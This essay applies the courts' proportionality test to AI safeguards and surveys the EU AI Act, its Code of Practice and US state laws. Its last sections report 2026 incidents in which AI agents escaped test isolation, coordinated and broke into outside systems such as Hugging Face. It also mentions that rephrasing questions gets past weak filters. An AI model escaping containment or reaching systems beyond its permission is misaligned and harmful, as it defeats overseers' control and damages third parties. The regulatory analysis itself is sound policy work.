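# Judging whether AI developers' safety measures are proportionate to the risk

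## What is a proportionality test, and what would it judge?

A proportionality test is an ordered set of questions that courts use to decide whether a government had a good enough reason for a measure that restricts people. Judges ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work equally well, and whether the gain is worth the burden. German courts developed the test, and courts in Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and elsewhere now use versions of it.

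AI regulators face a similar question. Suppose a company releases a new AI model. The company filters out answers about growing dangerous viruses, checks the identity of customers who want help with laboratory work, and keeps its own copy of the model under tight security. A regulator must then decide whether these precautions are too little, enough, or more than the risk warrants. Precautions can be excessive because a filter that stops a terrorist can also stop a vaccine researcher, and someone has to decide how many blocked researchers are too many.

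### Safeguards and what they cost

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People use them to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities can help someone break into a hospital's network or make a weapon. A safeguard is anything a developer does to reduce such risks, and every kind has drawbacks.

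| Safeguard | What the developer does | Cost to the developer | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for refusal | Trains the model to decline dangerous requests | Staff time, and sometimes a less useful model | Harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones get no answer |
| Filtering | Runs a separate program that scans requests and answers and blocks some of them | Extra computing on every request | Slower answers, and wrongly blocked work |
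| Vetting users | Checks who customers are before unlocking sensitive functions | Staff, and customers who give up | Paperwork, delay, loss of privacy |
| Monitoring | Searches records of use for signs of misuse | Staff, and the duty to keep the records safe | Loss of privacy |
| Securing the model | Protects the model's files from theft | Security spending, slower work for its own researchers | Outsiders cannot download the model to study or adapt it |
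| Delaying or limiting release | Holds the model back, or offers it to a few customers first | Lost revenue, lost ground to competitors | Benefits arrive late or not at all |

Some of these burdens fall on users rather than developers. A crude filter is cheap to build but blocks some users' harmless questions. Vetting customers costs the developer more, but lets it relax the filter for someone like a university virologist. Choosing between safeguards therefore also means choosing who bears the burden. Part of the burden on users is hard to detect, because a student who gets a refusal usually closes the window without complaining.

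### The four steps

To illustrate the test, suppose a town council closes the street outside a primary school to all cars, day and night, all year, because cars have hit children there. A resident who can no longer drive to her garage challenges the closure in court.

The judge first asks whether the council had a legitimate aim, and protecting children clearly is one. If the council had closed the street to raise the value of the mayor's house, the closure would fail at this step and the case would end. Few measures fail here, because governments can nearly always name a respectable purpose.

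The next step is suitability, which requires the measure to contribute to its aim to at least a minimum degree. Preventing a few accidents would be enough. The closure would fail only if it made no difference, for instance because every accident on the police's list happened on a different road.

Necessity is stricter, because it requires that no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well. Suppose the accidents all happened in the half hour before lessons and the half hour after. Closing the street for only that hour a day would protect just as many children and let the resident use her garage for the other 23, so closing it around the clock is unnecessary. Speed bumps would burden her even less, but if they prevented only half of the accidents, they would not achieve the aim equally well, and the council could reject them without failing this step. Because an alternative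 has to work equally well, the government remains free to choose how much protection it wants, and the court only stops it from imposing burdens that add no protection.

The last step is balancing, where the judge asks whether the burden of a suitable and necessary measure still outweighs its benefit. The burden is everything the measure imposes on the people it affects, including expense, delay, intrusion and, for AI, refusals of useful requests. Suppose the one-hour closure prevents one bruised knee every ten years but blocks the only road to the hospital at the busiest time of day. A court may strike it down even though no milder measure would have prevented the injury. At this stage the judge can also return to the speed bumps and ask whether the closure's extra protection is worth the extra burden.

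### How the test spread

Prussia's highest administrative court developed an early form of the test in the late nineteenth century to limit the wide discretion that statutes gave the police. After the Second World War, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court brought the test into constitutional law, largely taking its existence for granted. From then on, parliament also had to satisfy the test whenever it passed a statute limiting a fundamental right.

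The best-known early case is the Pharmacy judgment of June 1958. A licensed pharmacist wanted to open a shop in the Bavarian town of Traunreut. The authorities refused him a permit under a state law that allowed a new pharmacy only where it was needed to supply the area with medicines and would not undermine neighbouring pharmacies' business. Bavaria defended the law on health grounds, arguing that competition among too many pharmacies would lead struggling pharmacists to lower their standards or oversell medicines.

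The Court accepted that public health was very important, then ranked restrictions on a profession by severity. Rules on how people do their work are the mildest. Training and examination requirements are more severe, since they decide who may enter the profession. A cap on numbers is the most severe, because applicants can do nothing to satisfy it. The more severe the restriction, the stronger the reason the state needs, and lawmakers may choose a more severe kind only if they can show that a milder one would fail. Bavaria could not show this. Pharmacists could set up freely in Switzerland, and the judges saw no sign that public health had suffered there. Rules on how pharmacists work could deal with any remaining dangers, so the Court struck down the cap.

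Canada's Supreme Court set out its version of the test in a drug case, *R v Oakes*. Under section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act, a person whom a court found in possession of a narcotic had to prove that he did not mean to sell it, or be convicted of trafficking. David Oakes argued that this violated his right to be presumed innocent under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In the passages of the judgment reprinted by LawNow, a Canadian legal magazine, the Court stressed that the accused risked life imprisonment unless he could rebut the presumption that he meant to traffic, and found it irrational to infer that intent from a very small quantity of drugs. The law therefore failed the suitability step, which Canadian lawyers call "rational connection". *Oakes Case (R v. Oakes)* (Beaudoin, 2023) gives the same reason and adds the general rule behind it, that the means must not be arbitrary,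 unfair or irrational. The Court's docket for *Her Majesty the Queen v. David Edwin Oakes* records that the Court ruled on 28 February 1986 that section 8 had no force or effect.

Courts still use the test, though the statute is no longer in force. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a court first asks whether the legislative objective is "pressing and substantial", and only then whether the means are proportionate to it. To answer the second question, the court considers whether the means are rationally connected to the objective, then whether the law impairs the right as little as possible, and finally whether the law's effects are proportionate to its objective. A summary from Simon Fraser University describes the final part as a sliding scale, on which a more harmful measure needs a more important objective.

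EU law applied the same idea to the regulation of industry, which is closer to an AI developer's situation. In 1988 the Council, where member states' governments legislate, banned the use of certain hormones in livestock farming. A federation of animal-medicine makers and others challenged the British regulations that put part of the ban into effect, and the High Court in London asked the Court of Justice of the European Communities whether the ban was valid. The court's judgment, *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), known as *Fedesa*, set out the test. A ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate objective, the authorities must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims.

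The Court upheld the ban, rejecting the challengers' arguments at each step. On suitability, they argued that the ban could not be enforced and would create a dangerous black market. The Court replied that inspectors had other methods besides testing animals and meat, and that a rule allowing only "natural" hormones would not obviously prevent a black market either. On necessity, the challengers wanted the authorities to calm consumers with information and advice instead. The Court held that the Council could take the view that, given the needs of health protection, information and labels would not remove the barriers to trade between countries with different hormone rules. On balancing, the challengers pointed to heavy losses. The Court answered in one line that the objectives were important enough to justify "even substantial negative financial consequences for certain traders".

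British judges drew on Canada and Europe. In the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), Lord Sumption stated four requirements. The objective must be important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, the measure must be rationally connected to it, there must be no less intrusive measure available, and the result must strike a fair balance between the individual and the community. Courts still use this test. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court quoted it as the one trial judges had applied to two sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine. One froze a businessman's assets worldwide, and the other kept a yacht in the London docks.

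### Where the versions differ

Legal systems differ most on balancing. German lawyers treat it as a separate question, and often the decisive one. It is formally separate in Canada too, but the constitutional scholar Peter Hogg argued that a law which passes the earlier steps will probably pass this one automatically. The EU's Court of Justice often merges necessity and balancing, depending on how much discretion it thinks the authorities should have, and in *Fedesa* balancing took up a single sentence. Owen Dixon, Chief Justice of Australia, rejected the exercise altogether in a 1952 case on the limits of federal power. He held that once a law had a sufficient connection to its subject, it was not for the court to ask whether the law was disproportionate.

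Hogg's point fairly describes how judges behave. A court that has called an aim pressing, and has found no milder way to reach it, will rarely decide that the aim did not justify the burden. But the school street example shows why the last step is not logically redundant. Without it, the council could block the road to the hospital to prevent one bruised knee, provided no milder measure would prevent the same injury. The same problem arises with AI, because the last part of a risk is often the hardest to remove, and a regulator who stopped at the necessity step could demand almost any sacrifice to remove it.

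Courts also differ on how strict necessity is. In *Oakes*, the limit had to impair the right "as little as possible". Within months, in *R v Edwards Books and Art*, the Canadian court allowed legislatures a reasonable margin rather than holding them to a "precise line", as Simon Fraser University quotes it. Necessity still decides more Canadian cases than any other step. Quebec's requirement that shop signs be in French only failed this step because the province could have protected French while allowing smaller English words beside larger French ones. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Reed counted a milder alternative only if it would not unacceptably compromise the objective. That is somewhat looser than requiring the alternative to work "equally well", since one that works nearly as well might still count against the government.

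Courts also differ on which side must persuade them. In Canada, the government must justify the limit on the balance of probabilities. The Council faced a much easier test in *Fedesa*. Farm policy involved political choices that the treaty had given to the legislature, so the Court would strike down the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". The challengers said they had scientific evidence that the five hormones were safe, but the judges declined to examine it because national authorities disagreed about the danger and the Council could act on that disagreement. Bavaria got no such latitude from the judges in its case, who looked at the situation in Switzerland themselves. The strictness of review also varies within one country. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Doré v Barreau du Québec* (2012) that the full *Oakes* test does not apply when an official decides about a particular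 individual. The official weighs the Charter values against the aims of the statute, and a court then asks only whether the outcome was reasonable. A regulator's decision about one company is more like an official's decision about an individual than like a statute.

### Bank Mellat, step by step

Bank Mellat is a large Iranian commercial bank. On 9 October 2009 the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, ordered the UK financial sector to stop doing business with it and with an Iranian shipping line. The Treasury cited the risk to Britain from Iran's nuclear weapons programme, which it wanted to hinder by cutting off access to finance.

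The burden on the bank was heavy. According to Lord Sumption's judgment, it had issued letters of credit (promises to pay a seller when a deal goes through) worth about $11 billion in the year to March 2009, about a quarter of them through the UK. The bank put its lost revenue at about $25 million a year, and it could not draw on €183 million of its deposits in London. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, under which the Treasury acted, allowed only requirements that were proportionate to the risk. According to Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles*, a legal commentary on the case, the judges took that word to bring in the whole modern law of proportionality.

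The bank had no grounds to challenge the aim. Lord Sumption described nuclear proliferation as a matter of great importance to the security of Britain and the wider world.

The order failed on its connection to that aim. The judges found, by five votes to four, that the Treasury had not justified singling out this bank. The official press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) gives two reasons. First, the trial judge had found that the risk was inherent in banking and that comparable banks posed it too. Shutting out one bank would do little if a buyer of weapons parts could take the same business to another. Second, ministers had given Parliament a different justification, in some respects inconsistent with the one their lawyers gave in court.

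Necessity could also have been a serious problem for the order. The Act allowed the Treasury to take milder measures, such as requiring financial firms to check the bank more closely, monitor its dealings, or file regular reports on them. The Treasury instead chose the most severe measure and stopped all business with the bank. The majority's two objections did not depend on these alternatives, because a measure fails if its choice of target is irrational, whether or not a milder one was available. The four dissenters upheld the order as proportionate, so they had to accept that the milder measures would not have been enough.

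At the balancing step, the majority called the order "disproportionate to any contribution which it could rationally be expected to make". The fact that other banks posed the same risk counted against the Treasury twice, because it weakened the connection and also left almost nothing to set against the bank's losses. Lord Sumption had warned that the requirements, though logically separate, "inevitably overlap".

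The dissenters, Lords Neuberger, Hope, Dyson and Reed, applied the same test as the majority but reached the opposite result because they thought the court should question the Treasury's judgment less closely. The two sides did not differ over the seriousness of the bank's losses or the nuclear danger. The dissenters thought that ministers deserved a wide margin in such matters, that there were good reasons for not including every other Iranian bank, and that the statement to Parliament did not settle the point.

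The bank also won on procedure, by six votes to three. The Treasury had given it no notice and no chance to respond. The majority held that fairness normally requires such a chance when the government targets a specific person, unless the statute rules it out or a warning would be impractical or defeat the purpose. A warning would not have defeated the purpose here, since the bank could rearrange its affairs as easily after the order as before. The three dissenters on this point argued that Parliament had laid down a detailed procedure, with a right to go to court afterwards, and that judges should not rewrite it.

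### Why the order matters

Five judges condemned the Treasury's order without having to say how much nuclear risk is worth $25 million a year. That is the main attraction of taking the steps in sequence. Go back to the school street, and suppose the council has five options with these effects over ten years:

- A larger warning sign prevents no accidents.
- Speed bumps prevent two.
- A traffic officer also prevents two, at a much higher cost than bumps.
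- Closing the street for the hour around lessons prevents four.
- Closing it day and night also prevents four.

The suitability step removes the sign. The necessity step removes the officer, because the bumps protect as well with less burden, and the permanent closure, because the one-hour closure protects as well with less burden. That leaves the bumps and the one-hour closure. The closure prevents two more accidents but inconveniences more people, so choosing between them is the first point at which anyone has to compare accidents with inconvenience. In general, the necessity step removes any option if another protects at least as well with less burden, so among the options that remain, more protection always comes with a higher burden.

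Leaving balancing until last limits how much depends on the most disputed step. Suitability and necessity are mostly questions of fact that evidence can help answer. Balancing requires comparing unlike things, and critics say that judges just follow their preferences when they do it. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy proposed a weight formula to constrain this step for that reason. A judge who starts with balancing might spend time weighing the permanent closure, even though the option of a one-hour closure already makes it unnecessary.

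The government can also tell what to fix from the step at which its measure failed. If the measure fails at suitability, doing more of it will not help. If it fails at necessity, the government can keep its aim in full and switch to the milder means. The government has to accept less protection than it wanted only if the measure fails at balancing.

The necessity and balancing steps are harder to separate when burdens fall on different people. The traffic officer costs taxpayers money, while speed bumps annoy drivers and shake the buses. Calling either one the "lower burden" requires judging whose trouble counts for more. This difficulty comes up constantly with AI safeguards, because a filter mostly burdens users, while vetting puts more of the cost on the developer. Even if the two reduce the risk equally, a regulator cannot say which is milder without deciding how to compare a refused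 question with a dollar of staff time. That decision brings some balancing into the necessity step, and it would be better to admit this than to present the answer as fact.

### A court reviews a government, a regulator reviews a company

In all four cases, someone complained that the state had gone too far. A pharmacist could not open a shop, an accused man had to prove his innocence, drug makers lost a market and a bank lost its business. The test suits that complaint because failing it at necessity or balancing means the government imposed too much. A regulator looking at an AI developer will more often worry that the company has done too little, and the usual test would not catch that. A developer with one weak filter could pass because the filter has a good aim, helps a little and burdens hardly anyone. German constitutional law has a separate test for insufficient protection, and a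 regulator would need something like it.

The parties also differ. When a government restricts a citizen, it claims to speak for the public, and the citizen bears the burden. A developer speaks for itself. It profits from the release, pays for some of the safeguards and passes other costs to its users, while misuse of the model might harm people who have never used it. A court may assume that an elected legislature's choice already reflects the public's interests, but a regulator cannot assume this of a company's choice. The Council's latitude in *Fedesa* rested on its political responsibilities under the treaty, and no AI company has those responsibilities.

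Regulators do have an advantage in timing. Judges usually become involved late and decide on the record that the parties bring them. The Supreme Court ruled on the Treasury's order against Bank Mellat in June 2013, more than two years after the order had expired in October 2010. A regulator with the right powers can ask for test results before a model's release, require another safeguard, and reassess when the model or the evidence changes. It can also propose a combination of safeguards that neither side had suggested, whereas a court mostly upholds or strikes down the measure before it.

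If the regulator orders a particular developer to add a safeguard, under a law such as the EU AI Act, the order is a government measure, so the developer can challenge it in court, as the hormone makers and Bank Mellat did. The judges would then apply the ordinary proportionality test to the order, asking whether a milder one would have worked equally well. In Britain, they would probably also ask whether the developer had a chance to respond before the order took effect.

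## What do AI laws now ask regulators to judge?

The EU lets its regulator judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, while the American states that have legislated mostly let theirs check only whether the developer published a safety plan and kept to it. Suppose a developer's plan promises to filter out questions about dangerous viruses, and the developer installs exactly the filter it described, but anyone who rephrases a question gets past it. A regulator who may judge the quality of safeguards could act against the developer, but one who may only check compliance with the plan could not, because the developer did what it said it would.

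| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What the regulator can judge |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against frontier developers since 2 August 2026 | Whether safeguards are good enough |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whether the developer published a plan, followed it and told the truth about it |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
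| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Three federal proposals | Not law | Whether a model is too dangerous to allow |

### The duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risks are large-scale risks that come from the abilities of the most capable models, such as harm to public health or security that can spread through the many products built on one model. Under Article 55, these companies must test their models, including by attacking them, and "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) and protect their models with adequate cybersecurity.

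The Act sets a standard for some of these duties. Tests must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and cybersecurity must be "adequate". But the Act does not specify how far companies must go to meet its duty to mitigate risk, which covers filters, customer checks and delayed releases. The standard has to come from somewhere else, because "mitigate" could be read as requiring only a very slight reduction in risk or the removal of all risk, and neither reading is workable.

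Article 56, which deals with codes of practice, requires the AI Office and a board of member states' representatives to aim for codes whose measures against systemic risk are "proportionate to the risks" and take account of severity and probability. This duty falls on those overseeing a code and binds developers only indirectly. Unlike the courts' balancing step, it compares a measure only with the risk and doesn't mention burdens such as the vaccine researcher's blocked questions. This comparison has one advantage for a regulator of companies, because a safeguard can be disproportionate by being too weak as well as too strong.

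Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that companies can meet to be legally presumed compliant. A company that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Commission will therefore have to decide what counts as adequate for Meta, and the Act gives it very little guidance.

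### From a question to a recall

In the example of the company with the weak filter, Article 92 lets the AI Office first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its tests and internal safeguards. The Office can then evaluate the model if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards, such as a better filter. The Commission can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

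These requests are effectively binding, because a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to demand a safeguard depends on concern about the risk, so a company can receive a request even if it followed its own plan exactly.

Read literally, Article 93 makes it easier for the Commission to take a model off the market than to demand a better filter. The article lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and legal representatives in the EU, but it omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation and a serious concern before it can demand a better filter. The power to have a model withdrawn has no such condition and is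 limited only by the phrase "where necessary and appropriate", which applies to all the powers in the article.

A court is unlikely to accept that reading. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, and it applied to the hormone ban in *Fedesa* without the ban needing to mention it. A company facing a recall could argue that a better filter would have protected people equally well. The word "necessary" in Article 93 helps that argument, though the Act never defines the word.

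Article 101 names proportionality, but only as a consideration in setting fines. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, which is a far closer review than it gave the hormone ban in *Fedesa*. That power covers only fines. If a company challenges an order to improve a safeguard, the judges may well give the Commission the kind of latitude they gave the Council in *Fedesa*.

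Many cases may never reach a judge. During the structured dialogue, a company can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and Article 93 lets the Commission settle the case by making them binding. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with companies. Settling is quicker than litigation and probably suits both sides, but a regulator that settles in private has less need to explain what standard it applied, and other developers learn less from the result.

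### Access and emergency measures

In July 2026, before the AI Office's powers took effect, The Next Web reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to several of the models it was supposed to supervise, including Anthropic's Mythos. That month, the Commission adopted detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page of an independent AI Act website.

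The access that the Commission requests must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It can include the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's own staff have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which is sensible because a company that could watch the tests could prepare its model for them. But the Commission must specify the access it wants and set a time limit. The regulation's preamble justifies this requirement partly on grounds of proportionality, used here in the traditional way, to protect the company from the regulator.

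The strongest power is for emergencies. Suppose that two days after a new model goes on sale, users have got it to write working instructions for a nerve agent. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find a prima facie infringement, meaning that on first examination the company appears to have broken the Act.

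Because of the infringement condition, the Commission could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had done everything the law required. In practice, the vagueness of "assess and mitigate" will probably help the Commission, since a company whose model provides nerve agent recipes will struggle to show that it mitigated the risk. The provision does not require the Commission to try a milder measure first, such as switching off the model's answers on chemistry. To argue that it should, a company would have to rely on the general principle of proportionality.

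Before fining a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and give access to the file. Bank Mellat, by contrast, had no warning before the Treasury's order. The provision on interim measures, however, mentions no prior hearing, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a general right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them.

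The Commission can reopen a closed case if the safety measures prove ineffective, if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. This power suits the technology because a filter that was good enough when the case closed may be useless six months later if users have found a way round it.

### What the Code adds

In July 2025 the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, whose drafting was led by independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), turned the bare duty to mitigate risk into a procedure. A company that signs must identify the systemic risks of its model, estimate how likely and severe they are, and decide whether they are acceptable. It writes its own criteria for that decision, usually as tiers of capability, and must leave a safety margin. Under Commitment 4, it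 may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as holding the model back or adding safeguards, then repeat the assessment.

Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safeguards that are robust enough against people who try to defeat them. Its examples include cleaning the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and admitting only vetted users at first, but it leaves the choice to the company. The weak filter would probably not meet this requirement, because rephrasing a question is one of the simplest attacks.

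Measure 7.2 requires the company to give the AI Office a report before release that justifies in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also explain how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. If the company with the virus filter justified its release on the grounds that the model contains less knowledge than a good textbook, it would also have to state that this justification would fail once further training added to that knowledge.

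This arrangement is somewhat circular, because safeguards are appropriate if they make the risk acceptable, and the risk is acceptable if it meets criteria that the company wrote. The Code still constrains companies because they must also justify their criteria, and because signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office can therefore reject criteria that are too lax. But it starts from the company's argument rather than a limit of its own, and a company with good lawyers and a large research staff will usually have a plausible argument.

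The Code's recitals, the opening statements of principle that guide its interpretation, give the Office slightly more guidance. Under recital (a), appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This is probably the most usable standard in the chapter. If three competitors run filters that catch rephrased questions, a company whose filter does not would need to explain why. The comparison is useless when every developer's filter is weak. The standard can also be too strict, since a company can rarely rule out even a small risk conclusively.

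Recital (c), on proportionality, repeats that companies should assess and mitigate risks in proportion to their size. It concludes only that the degree of scrutiny, and especially the detail of the paperwork, should match the risk, so a company with a fairly harmless model can write a shorter report. That is reasonable, but it hardly helps an official decide whether a filter is strong enough or blocks too many students.

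Recital (f) comes closer to the courts' questions, although it is framed as encouragement for innovation. It favours targeted methods that reduce a danger without losing useful abilities, such as reducing biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". This at least recognises that safety measures can burden the vaccine researcher. The recital also encourages alternatives that are at least as safe and more efficient. A court applying the necessity test makes the same comparison, but uses it to strike down the more burdensome measure. Under the Code, a company may adopt the more efficient method or ignore it.

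### How the three steps dropped out of the Code

Earlier drafts were much closer to the courts' language. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published that November, defined proportionality by the last three of the courts' steps: suitability, necessity and a burden that is not excessive. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, kept all three. The final text, published four months later, does not include them.

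| Step | Drafts of November 2024 and March 2025 | Nearest equivalent in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Measures must be suitable for their end | Safeguards must be "appropriate" and robust (Measure 5.1) |
| Necessity | Measures must be necessary for their end | Companies may use more efficient methods that are at least as safe (recital f) |
| Balancing | The burden must not be excessive | Targeted methods that keep useful abilities count as progress (recital f) |

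The loss is easy to overstate. The steps applied to the Code's own measures, meaning the demands the drafters were about to make of companies, and were never a test of whether a company's filter was strong enough. They were also part of a drafting plan at the front of each document, alongside other instructions the drafters had set themselves, and that plan was no longer needed once the drafting was over.

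The drafters still kept several of the plan's principles as recitals. The principle on innovation became recital (f), and the one on smaller companies became recital (h). The one on proportionality became recital (c), but without its definition. The drafters gave no reason for this in the recital. One likely explanation is that companies could have used the definition to oppose any measure they disliked, by asking the AI Office to prove that the measure was necessary.

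In another, smaller change, the final recital refers to "greater efficiency", where the *Third Draft* proposed to recognise alternatives that were equally safe and "less burdensome". The earlier wording more naturally includes what users lose, because "efficiency" sounds more like a reference to the developer's budget.

The loss of key performance indicators, which are measurable signs of compliance, may matter more to a regulator. The *First Draft* included a plan to attach them to its measures. It outlined an if-then rule under which a model found to have a certain capability would need certain safeguards, with indicators to show whether they were in place. By March 2025 the drafters had dropped the indicators and told readers not to expect them in the final version. The Code does not specify, for example, how many rephrased questions a filter must catch.

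### The American states ask for a plan

California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before release.

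California's statute uses the word "adequate", but the company itself reviews whether its safety measures are adequate. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that publishes no framework, breaks its own framework, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially false statement about the risk. The statute does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. The company with the weak filter would not be penalized if it had described the filter honestly, but it would violate the ban on false statements if it had called the filter robust while knowing otherwise.

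New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state would have had to judge the risk itself, and probably the safeguards too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

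*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. How much the audits add depends on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only checks whether the company follows its published framework would approve the weak filter every year.

Holding companies to their own published promises, as the states do, is much easier than judging the safety measures themselves, because few people in a state attorney general's office can tell a good virus filter from a bad one. Publication also lets researchers and journalists compare companies' plans. But this approach gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. And if a law only lets regulators check whether a company kept its promises, they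 cannot use it to judge whether the company's safety measures are proportionate to the risk.

The three proposals in Congress would give the federal government much more power. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Any official who decides whether to approve or block a model has to judge, at least implicitly, whether its safeguards are enough for the danger. Giving that official more power makes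 it more important for the law to state a test for that judgment.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

The first cases concern the isolation of models during testing, a safeguard that most users never see. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

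Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests, and by September it had reported a fourth incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been told the exercise was a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

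The timing was awkward for the Commission, whose enforcement powers began on 2 August. It was already in talks with both companies on 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained to The Next Web about the Hugging Face attack, saying "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

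Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Office would have less reason to ask this if its role were only to check published plans. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

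By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

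### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The investigations may fail before anyone judges a safeguard, because the Act may not cover models that escape during testing, a question Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised. *Article 2* exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. More relevant here, it also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. *Recital 25* explains that lawmakers wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, and it extends the exemption to research aimed at a commercial product.

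The law's wording more plainly supports the lawyers who doubt the Commission's case, because the exemption refers to testing and both companies were testing. If the exemption applies, the companies presumably had no duty to report serious incidents either, and Benifei's complaint would be about a gap in the law rather than a breach of it.

The Commission can respond that Article 55 requires companies to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Code also calls for companies to manage risk during development, before and after release. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also covers only the period before a model goes on the market, so a company testing a model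 it already sells would have trouble relying on the exemption.

Article 2's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that limit may not apply to what happened on Hugging Face's systems. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This suggests a planned trial, and neither company planned to test its models on somebody else's computers.

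The exemption is probably best read as protecting the experiment without excusing a company from managing the risks of a model it is bringing to market. Otherwise a developer could run its most dangerous tests with the fewest precautions, because the law would apply only after they ended. But the Act's wording does not require that reading, and a court might decide that only lawmakers can close the gap. California's SB 53, though modest, is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to cover catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight.

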